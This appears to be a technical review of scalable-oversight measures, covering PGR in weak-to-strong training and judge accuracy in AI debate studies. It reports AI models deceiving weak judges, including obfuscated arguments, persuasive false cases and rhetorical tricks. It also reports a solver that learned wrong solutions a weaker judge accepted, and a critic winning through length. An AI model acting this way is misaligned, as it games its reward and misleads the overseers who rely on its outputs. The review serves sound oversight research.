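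Two observations support the explanation. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. They also gained less from stopping training at the best point. Burns and colleagues measured this gain by checking the student against ground truth during training and keeping the best version. They call this cheating because it is impossible on a task without an answer key. Compared with stopping on the basis of weak labels, it added about 15 percentage points to PGR under plain finetuning and about 5 under the confidence loss, on language tasks with large gaps. Any study that picks its stopping point this way reports a PGR that a real supervisor could not have reached.

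### The same ratio from different scores

Scores of 60, 75 and 90 give a PGR of 0.5, and so do scores of 80, 82 and 84, but the second result is much less reliable.

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student scores one point more | 95% margin on a 500-question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.53 | ±0.13 |
| 80 | 82 | 84 | 0.50 | 0.75 | ±0.84 |

The margins of error include only chance variation in the student's own score. Even so, the second experiment's result is consistent with the student recovering none of the performance gap or all of it.

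Errors in the other two scores matter too. For small errors, written as Δ:

change in PGR ≈ [Δ*S* − (1 − PGR) × Δ*W* − PGR × Δ*C*] / (*C* − *W*)

PGR divides the student's improvement over its supervisor by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so a narrow gap magnifies every error. When PGR is close to 1, an error in the ceiling affects it about as much as an error in the student's score, while an error in the supervisor's score hardly matters. High PGR values therefore depend heavily on the ceiling, which comes from a training run done only for comparison.

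*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for one of its student models, so the spread in PGR is nearly five times as wide as the spread in accuracy.

Averaging across datasets can make this worse. If a student recovers 15 of 30 points on one dataset and loses 2 points on another with a 2-point gap, the two PGRs are 0.5 and −1. Their average is −0.25, although the student gained 13 of a possible 32 points overall. Burns and colleagues report medians across the language tasks, which are less sensitive to a single extreme value.

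Even with accurate scores, a higher PGR need not mean a better student. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used an old network, AlexNet, to supervise classifiers built on two newer ones:

| Student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The ViT student classified more images correctly than either the ResNet student or the ResNet model trained on ground-truth labels. Its PGR is lower because there was a larger gap between its weak supervisor's accuracy and its own accuracy with ground-truth labels. Someone choosing a classifier would want the ViT student, but its lower PGR would concern someone worried about how much of a model's ability goes unused under weak supervision, because a smaller share of the gap was recovered.

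### A ceiling that is too low, and a floor that is too low

The same student can receive a different PGR depending on how well the researchers train the ceiling model. In the earlier example, with scores of 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 0.5. If the large model could have reached 95% with better training on ground truth, the true PGR is 15/35, or 0.43. If poor training had left the ceiling at 80%, the reported PGR would have been 0.75, and at 75% it would have been 1, or full recovery.

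A ceiling run can underperform because it stopped too soon, used an unsuitable learning rate or had too little data. This can happen unintentionally, since researchers with a new method naturally spend their time tuning the student and may run the ceiling once with default settings. A fair comparison requires equal effort on both, as when Burns and colleagues added the extra training step to their ceiling.

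PGR can also be misleading because its floor is the supervisor's score, and the large model may already beat that score before any weak training. On chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no finetuning. Such a student can have a positive PGR even though training on the weak labels made it worse.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak-to-strong" for a somewhat different setup. It improves a small model through reinforcement learning, then transfers the change in that model's behaviour to a stronger model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the small teacher scored 51.3%, and training raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 72.5% to 77.6%. PGR would count the student's gain from the teacher's score, which is 26.3 points, although training added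 5.1 of them.

PGR doesn't compare the student with a large model trained directly on the limited set of correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds this comparison with an "outperforming ratio", which divides that large model's error by the student's, counting only error above the lowest achievable. If the ratio is below 1, weak-to-strong training wasted computing power, however high the PGR, because training the large model directly on those labels would have produced a lower error.

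### Accuracy, ROC AUC and the EleutherAI replication

The formula works with any measure of performance, and the choice of measure can change the result. Accuracy is the share of answers the model classifies correctly using a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

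Imagine a student that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.7. It separates them perfectly, so its ROC AUC is 1. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, no better than guessing, because it calls everything correct. A less extreme invented case gives two quite different PGRs:

| Measure | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% | 85% | 0.25 |
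| ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

This student has learned to tell good answers from bad ones, but its cut-off is badly placed, perhaps inherited from its supervisor. If people only need the most suspicious outputs ranked first, 0.91 is the better measure of success. A system that blocks or approves outputs without further checks also needs the right cut-off.

Burns and colleagues calculated PGR from accuracy, while EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments on open models, used ROC AUC, so their PGRs are not directly comparable. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. It excluded four of them because all three models scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

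That is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The results for the improvements were less convincing. The confidence loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a coin would come up heads that often about once in 75 attempts. But EleutherAI calls the evidence weak. Tests that also weigh the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the confidence loss must have done much worse than plain finetuning on some datasets, compared with its typical margin when it won.

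The result does not contradict OpenAI's. EleutherAI estimates that its models correspond to a region of the 2023 results where the confidence loss made little difference, and the large gains came from much larger students. The replication therefore does not independently check the jump from 25% to nearly 80% at that scale.

EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, dropping the 10% of examples with the most suspicious labels, and several other changes. None helped consistently, possibly because plain finetuning already elicits most of Llama 3 8B's knowledge of these tasks. The researchers add that a method may help on one dataset and hurt on another, so telling which has happened requires more reliable labels than the weak supervisor's.

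### Claims of more than 100%

Later papers have reported much higher values. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached 0.97 by having AI agents search for training methods, and Shi and colleagues exceeded 1.

Their method has two stages. In the first, the weak model answers each maths problem ten times, and the researchers train the strong model on the problems where the weak model's most common answer comes up often enough. This filtering removes many wrong labels but also many hard problems. In the second stage, the newly trained strong model therefore answers the discarded problems, about ten times each, and the researchers add its more consistent answers to the training set. They then train the original strong model on the enlarged set.

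The tests were the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K and the harder problems in MATH. The table shows the best two-stage result for each pair of models.

| Models and test | Supervisor | Plain student | Two-stage student | Ceiling | Plain PGR | Two-stage PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 0.36 | 1.21 |
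| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 0.66 | 1.27 |

The improvement over plain finetuning looks real. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the improvement with Llama 3 is 6.3 points. The worst of the 16 two-stage settings scored 79.4%, compared with 75.2% for the student with plain finetuning.

The evidence that PGR exceeds 1 is much weaker. On GSM8K, the Llama 3 student beat the ceiling by 15 questions. On MATH, where the main test had 500 questions, the leads were 10 questions for Llama 3 and 11 for DeepSeek. These results are also the best of many attempts. The 16 settings on GSM8K differed in how consistent an answer had to be at each stage, and their PGRs ranged from 0.82 to 1.21, with a median of 1.04. Picking the setting with the highest score on the test itself favours settings that scored well by chance.

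Shi and colleagues checked part of this. Because a single question on the 500-question test is worth 0.2 points, they retested ten of the two-stage DeepSeek models on a version with about 5,000 questions. Six of the ten had a PGR above 1 on the small test, but only three did on the large one, and the model that had scored 1.27 dropped to 1.07. They attribute the lower values to the supervisor's lower score on the larger test and conclude that the small test is reliable enough. But if the supervisor had kept its old score, that model's PGR would still have dropped to 1.09. Nearly all of the drop came from the student's lead over the ceiling, which shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8, and a lead of 0.8 could easily be chance.

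If some of these students really are better than the ceiling, the most likely reason is that the ceiling run didn't get the most out of the strong model. The ground truth for a maths problem includes a particular written solution, and a model may learn more from solutions in its own style, or in a similar model's, than from the official ones. Errors in the ground truth could have the same effect. Either way, a PGR of 1.27 reflects the ceiling as much as the student, and it doesn't mean that the weak supervisor passed on more than the truth. The DeepSeek student with that PGR still got nearly four out of five MATH problems wrong, and a third round of the method, with a PGR of 1.34, raised its accuracy only to 22.4%.

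On SciQ, a set of science questions closer to the tasks used in 2023, the same method gave PGRs of 0.66 and 0.61 with two Qwen students.

### What to report beside the ratio

A reader can calculate PGR from the three raw scores but can't recover those scores from PGR alone. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but reports test accuracy in its main text because accuracy gives a more detailed picture. A results table can include both measures by adding one column.

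Reporting raw scores also lets readers catch mistakes. In their main text, Shi and colleagues give the plain Llama 3 student an accuracy of 18.2% on MATH and a PGR of 0.36. With a supervisor at 23.8% and a ceiling at 33.2%, 18.2% would give a PGR of −0.60. The appendix lists 27.2%, which matches the reported PGR, so the 18.2% is evidently a misprint. If the paper had printed only the ratios, readers could not have noticed this mistake or one in the ratio itself.

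The large model's score before any weak training belongs beside the other three, for the reason that the chess results make plain.

A method's score also varies somewhat with the seed, a number that fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Authors should repeat all three runs, including the ceiling, with several seeds and say how many they used. If they tried 16 settings, they should choose the best one using one set of questions and report its score on another.

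The interval should be for PGR itself, since a margin of one point in accuracy may be 0.03 or 0.25 in the ratio, depending on the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A simple way to get one is to bootstrap the test set, which means drawing the same number of questions at random with repeats allowed, recomputing all three scores and the ratio, and doing this a few thousand times. All three models are scored on the same redrawn test each time, so changes in its difficulty partly cancel out in the ratio. The middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval for one set of trained models, and repeating the procedure across seeds adds the variation from training. If the ceiling falls below the supervisor in more than a handful of the redrawn tests, the gap is too small to divide by, and the experiment can support claims only about the raw scores.

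## Judge accuracy in debate studies

In weak-to-strong training, the weak supervisor labels examples without help. A debate study gives the supervisor, called the judge, arguments from two better-informed systems that defend opposite answers. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge then picks the correct answer.

### How a debate runs

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each system picks its own answer, and training rewards it only for winning the debate. After training, the debates are no longer needed, because a system that has learned to give answers it can defend can answer directly.

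Experimenters usually fix the answers beforehand, so that one debater is always right and the other always wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the reading-comprehension questions of QuALITY, which also served in the 2022 sandwiching experiment:

1. The researchers take a question about a science-fiction story and keep two of its answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.
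2. Two copies of a language model each get one answer to defend. Both can read the story, but the judge can't.
3. Each copy writes up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing. They do this three times, and from the second round on they can attack each other's earlier arguments.
4. The debaters can quote the story. A tool marks the quotes that match the text, and the instructions tell the judge to trust only those.
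5. The judge reads the whole exchange, at most 900 words, and chooses an answer. Guessing would score 50%.

This judge is weaker than the debaters only because it can't see the story. In other experiments, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less capable model, which is closer to the problem of reviewing a program too complicated for the reviewer.

### Whether truth has an advantage

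Debate is useful only if the side with the correct answer usually wins. Proponents hope that a debater defending a false answer will have to support it with at least one false claim, which an opponent needs to expose only once.

Khan and colleagues ran a debate tournament between 20 versions of four language models. They rated the debaters with Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a measure of skill, and gave each one separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Models were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models.

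One reason to doubt that this will always hold is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent can only guess which one. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a modified form of debate to reduce this risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also reports a suggestion that debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability.

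Judges may also find true claims no more persuasive than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident in their own answer, as judges usually aren't. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for a true claim also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive overall. These results may not carry over to debate, where an opponent can attack the false claim.

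Another possibility is that models argue better for what they believe, and that most of what they believe is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) used subjective questions with no correct answer, so neither side had the advantage of being right. Models were still more persuasive when the position they defended agreed with their prior beliefs. If this explains the advantage in the tournament, that advantage would not protect a judge when both debaters share a mistaken belief. Khan and colleagues also warn that their debaters had been through RLHF and tended towards honesty, so the result may not hold for deceptive models.

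### From no benefit to 88%

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole passage. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still scored about the same with arguments as without.

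A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with better debaters and longer debates. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and ask for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

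Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04). Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, but this assumes the sessions were independent, and they were not fully so because the same people took part repeatedly. The researchers also added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time. They ran checks with partial controls, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

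When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies, with no detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate.

Khan and colleagues made debates between language models work by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges who remained after training and filtering each answered 47 questions and got no feedback during the test.

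| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | With access to the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier study) |

By the calculation used for sandwiching, debate closed 63% of the gap between floor and ceiling accuracy for the model judge and 97% for human judges. However, the human ceiling of 89% comes from a broader set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher. If it were 95%, debate would have closed 80% of the gap for human judges.

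### Why the early results differ

The successful experiments differed from the failed ones in several ways, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one change. Letting judges interact with the debaters was probably not decisive, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read a finished debate.

Debate length and debater skill are more likely explanations for judges' errors. Judges chose wrongly in about 24 of the debates that Michael and colleagues studied. A quarter of these ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and in 46% the honest debater failed to use important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the correct debater, usually a poor choice of quotes, were the most common cause of error.

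Verified quotes also matter because, without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who can't see the text couldn't tell. With them, the debate partly works as a search tool, finding the relevant lines in a long document. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found less consistent benefits on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

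### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the debater itself, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a debater in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained a version of Llama 3 8B on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. The reward for each speech was how confident the judge would be in that debater's answer at the end of the debate, and training made speeches with higher rewards more likely.

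The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, finetuned on human verdicts. Before finetuning, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were right. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. The gain is small, but it matters because the reward did not use an answer key, and a real overseer would not have one either. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

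The study also included a tougher baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. So most of debate's lead in this experiment came from the judge seeing both sides, and relatively little from refutation, which the theory depends on. Double consultancy did not improve with training, though, so refutation may matter more with better debaters.

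### The comparison decides who wins

A debate always has one honest side, while a consultant may be honest every time or never. The score for consultancy therefore depends on a number that the researchers choose. Let *h* be the share of consultants who argue for the correct answer, *a* the share of those whose answer the judge accepts, and *b* the share of dishonest consultants whose answer the judge accepts. Then:

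consultancy accuracy = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *b*)

If a judge accepts 90% of honest consultants' answers and 50% of dishonest ones', the judge's accuracy is 70% when half of the consultants are honest (0.45 + 0.25) and 86% when nine in ten are (0.81 + 0.05). A debate protocol that scores 80% beats consultancy in the first case and loses to it in the second, although the judge and the consultants are equally skilled in both. The two protocols tie when three quarters of the consultants are honest.

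The same thing happens with real data. Michael and colleagues report how often judges believed honest and dishonest consultants, so we can calculate what the judges would have scored with a different mix of the two. The 88% in the table follows from the other figures if exactly half of the human consultants were honest. The last column assumes that judges would have behaved the same way with a different mix.

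| Condition | Honest side believed | Dishonest side believed | Accuracy, half honest | Accuracy, nine in ten honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 88% | 40% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 74% | 13% | 80% | 75% |

Both comparisons reverse. With human experts, debate goes from 10 points ahead to 1 point behind. With GPT-4, it goes from 2 points behind to 3 points ahead, because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it was dishonest.

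The researchers had consultants argue for the wrong answer half of the time because they designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. This makes consultancy a reasonable stress test, but a result against this baseline doesn't show that debate would beat asking a current assistant, which argues for wrong answers much less than half of the time.

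Another option is open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and defends it. This is closer to how people use assistants. It makes the baseline harder to beat and the result dependent on the model's accuracy and honesty.

### Agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that because current models are already fairly truthful, a weak judge who believes everything would be more accurate than one using any oversight protocol. In the example above, where nine in ten consultants are honest, believing all of them gives 90% accuracy, which is higher than with consultancy or debate.

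The benchmark instead uses the agent score difference, which compares the rewards for honesty and dishonesty. An AI agent argues for the true answer under some protocol, and the judge gives that answer a probability, *p*(true). On another run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one a probability, *p*(false). The agent score difference is the agent's reward in the first case minus its reward in the second. If the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probability, which is how Michael and colleagues scored their debaters, this becomes:

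agent score difference = log₂ *p*(true) − log₂ *p*(false)

A score of zero means that an agent earns as much by lying as by telling the truth. The score is exactly zero for a judge who believes everyone, however honest the agents are. If a judge's probabilities match the acceptance rates in the example, consultancy scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85, and debate with 80% accuracy scores log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2. The measure handles each case separately, so it requires no assumption about how many consultants are honest.

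It is also better suited to training, because developers who use a protocol to reward a model need honesty to earn a higher reward than dishonesty, whatever the model would have done by default.

The measure also has weaknesses. If the acceptance rates from Michael and colleagues stand in for probabilities, human debate scores 2.4 and human consultancy 1.1, which fits their conclusion. But GPT-4 consultancy scores 2.5, the highest of the four, and GPT-4 debate only 1.8. Consultancy ranks first because GPT-4 lied badly, and a better liar would change that ranking. A high score is therefore reassuring only if the researchers seriously tried to elicit persuasive false arguments from the agent.

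A logarithmic score can also be high when the judge is useless. Suppose the judge hears a case for each answer, then gives the true answer a probability of 8% and the false answer 1%. The difference between their base-2 logarithms is 3, even though the judge rejects both answers. Judge accuracy is therefore still worth reporting alongside the score.

### People judging newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use much stronger debaters, and several measure judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The reported 10-point advantage for debate is the difference in final accuracy. The debate group started 1.8 points ahead, so the difference between the two changes is 8.3 points. Consultancy lowered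 accuracy most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debates and recruited 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and roughly half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges saw only three short speeches from each side, and no hidden quotes or sources.

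Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant improvement (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. However, the judges who saw debates started 10 points lower, and their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the 9-point difference in final accuracy a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The study shows that debates can correct false beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they leave people more accurate than consultancy does.

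Combining judges helped more. Pooling several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confident verdicts were also more often correct. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100. Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with higher accuracy, reaching 94% on the 65% of questions where human judges were most confident. An overseer could use debate for the questions where judges are confident and handle the rest another way.

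In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily rhetoric can sway human judges. They generated debates about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: framing the case early, logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a significant effect on its own.

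The persuasion worked despite an opponent, which is what debate should prevent. The estimate is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. They also told the debaters to use the tricks, so the study can't show whether models would learn them from training.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Having both sides write at the same time, as Khan et al. and Carro et al. did, avoids any effect of speaking order.

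### Models judging newer models

Results with model judges are more mixed. On the same debates about science and technology, Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had more room to confuse them than to help them.

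Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic of the same type states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, so no model has to defend an answer it judges wrong.

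The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything can have high accuracy when most solutions are right, but its macro-F1 will be low. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges with correct verdicts had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
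|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge started summarising the critic's claims instead of checking them. The first gain also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

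Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is still useful because researchers can check both conditions before running any debates. It also fits the sandwiching results, where people gained little from an assistant whose mistakes they could not detect.

Most of the benefit came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions, which is valuable in training because an approved mistake teaches the model to repeat it. A full exchange with rebuttals did no better than a single critique, and the judge reached the same verdict with either one 94% to 99% of the time in the three successful pairs. Together with the double-consultancy result, this suggests that much of the measured benefit of debate comes from having a second opinion.

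Debate can also fail when the judge is much weaker than the system being overseen. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between unequal players and estimates how often a chain of increasingly strong overseers would succeed. The estimated success rate for debate is 51.7% at an Elo gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player would normally win about 10 games in 11. The study's three other games have rates of 9% to 14% at the same gap. The rate for debate falls as the overseen system gets stronger.

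### When the judge's verdict is the reward

All of these scores come from verdicts on finished arguments, but in training a model gets thousands of chances to discover what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style maths problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model judged them without access to the correct answers. In the debate version, the Flash model also played a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

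Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as correlated with the truth as at the start, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Maintaining accuracy matters more than how high it peaks, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

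The best accuracy was 74.7% for the solver trained with a critic, 72.6% for the one trained without a critic, and 77.3% for one trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as 45% of the performance gap recovered (PGR), or 2.1 of 4.7 points. They measure the gap from the best result without a critic, so the figure isn't comparable with PGR in weak-to-strong training, which is measured from the weak supervisor's performance. The judge model solves 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that baseline, PGR would be 76% with a critic and 56% without one.

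In early trials of the protocol, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because their length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

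## How results change with the task

Most of the successful debate experiments used QuALITY, where the judge's main handicap is that it can't see the story. Future overseers will have other handicaps, and a method that makes up for one handicap may not help with another.

### Three ways for a supervisor to be weak

Consider someone who has to approve a large program.

- **Hidden text:** the reviewer could understand any file but has no time to open most of them.
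- **Missing knowledge:** the reviewer reads the code that encrypts passwords but doesn't know that researchers broke this form of encryption years ago.
- **Weaker reasoning:** the reviewer has every relevant line and fact, but can't work out what happens when two parts of the program run at once.

When the text is hidden from the reviewer, the reviewer mainly needs to see the right lines. A debater can quote them, and even a weak reviewer can use a simple text search to confirm that the quotes are genuine. An opponent can add lines that the other side left out, which is an advantage over having a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancies with human experts arose because the consultant obscured the evidence.

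A reviewer's lack of knowledge is harder to make up for. If one debater claims that the encryption is broken and the other denies it, a reviewer who can't find a contradiction or consult an outside source has to guess whom to believe.

When the reviewer is weaker at reasoning, debate helps if an opponent can find a faulty step and the reviewer can see the fault without following the rest of the argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and the reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time. The reviewer has a 13% chance of judging all 200 steps correctly, but a 99% chance of being right if the debate comes down to a single disputed step.

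Real tasks often combine these handicaps. The sandwiching participants who had five minutes for a story that takes 20 minutes to read were close to having the text hidden from them. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor and student normally see the same input, so the supervisor's handicap is a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability.

### Debate on nine tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of debate across these handicaps. It used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine datasets.

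| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA-extractive (hard science questions with a hidden expert explanation) | The text |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU (exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GPQA (the science questions alone), GSM8K (school maths), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) | Knowledge or reasoning ability, if the judge is a weaker model |
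| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Nothing, because judge and debaters were the same model |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images. Debates lasted three rounds.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all types of task, though Kenton and colleagues call the difference on the image task significant in their main text and not in their appendix. However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and they concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

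A harder test is whether debate beats the judge's own answer with no help at all.

| Judge | Hidden text: debate compared with answering without the text | Nothing hidden: debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

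On the image task, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for oversight, because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that when nothing was hidden from these judges, debate helped them slightly or not at all. The positive result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because with four judges tested, one p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance.

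On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even a weak model, did best when it read the text itself instead of judging a debate about it. Debate is therefore worth using on these tasks only if the judge can't read the text.

### Why the judges went wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opposing argument, which reduced the problem to a single step, but the judge still got that step wrong.

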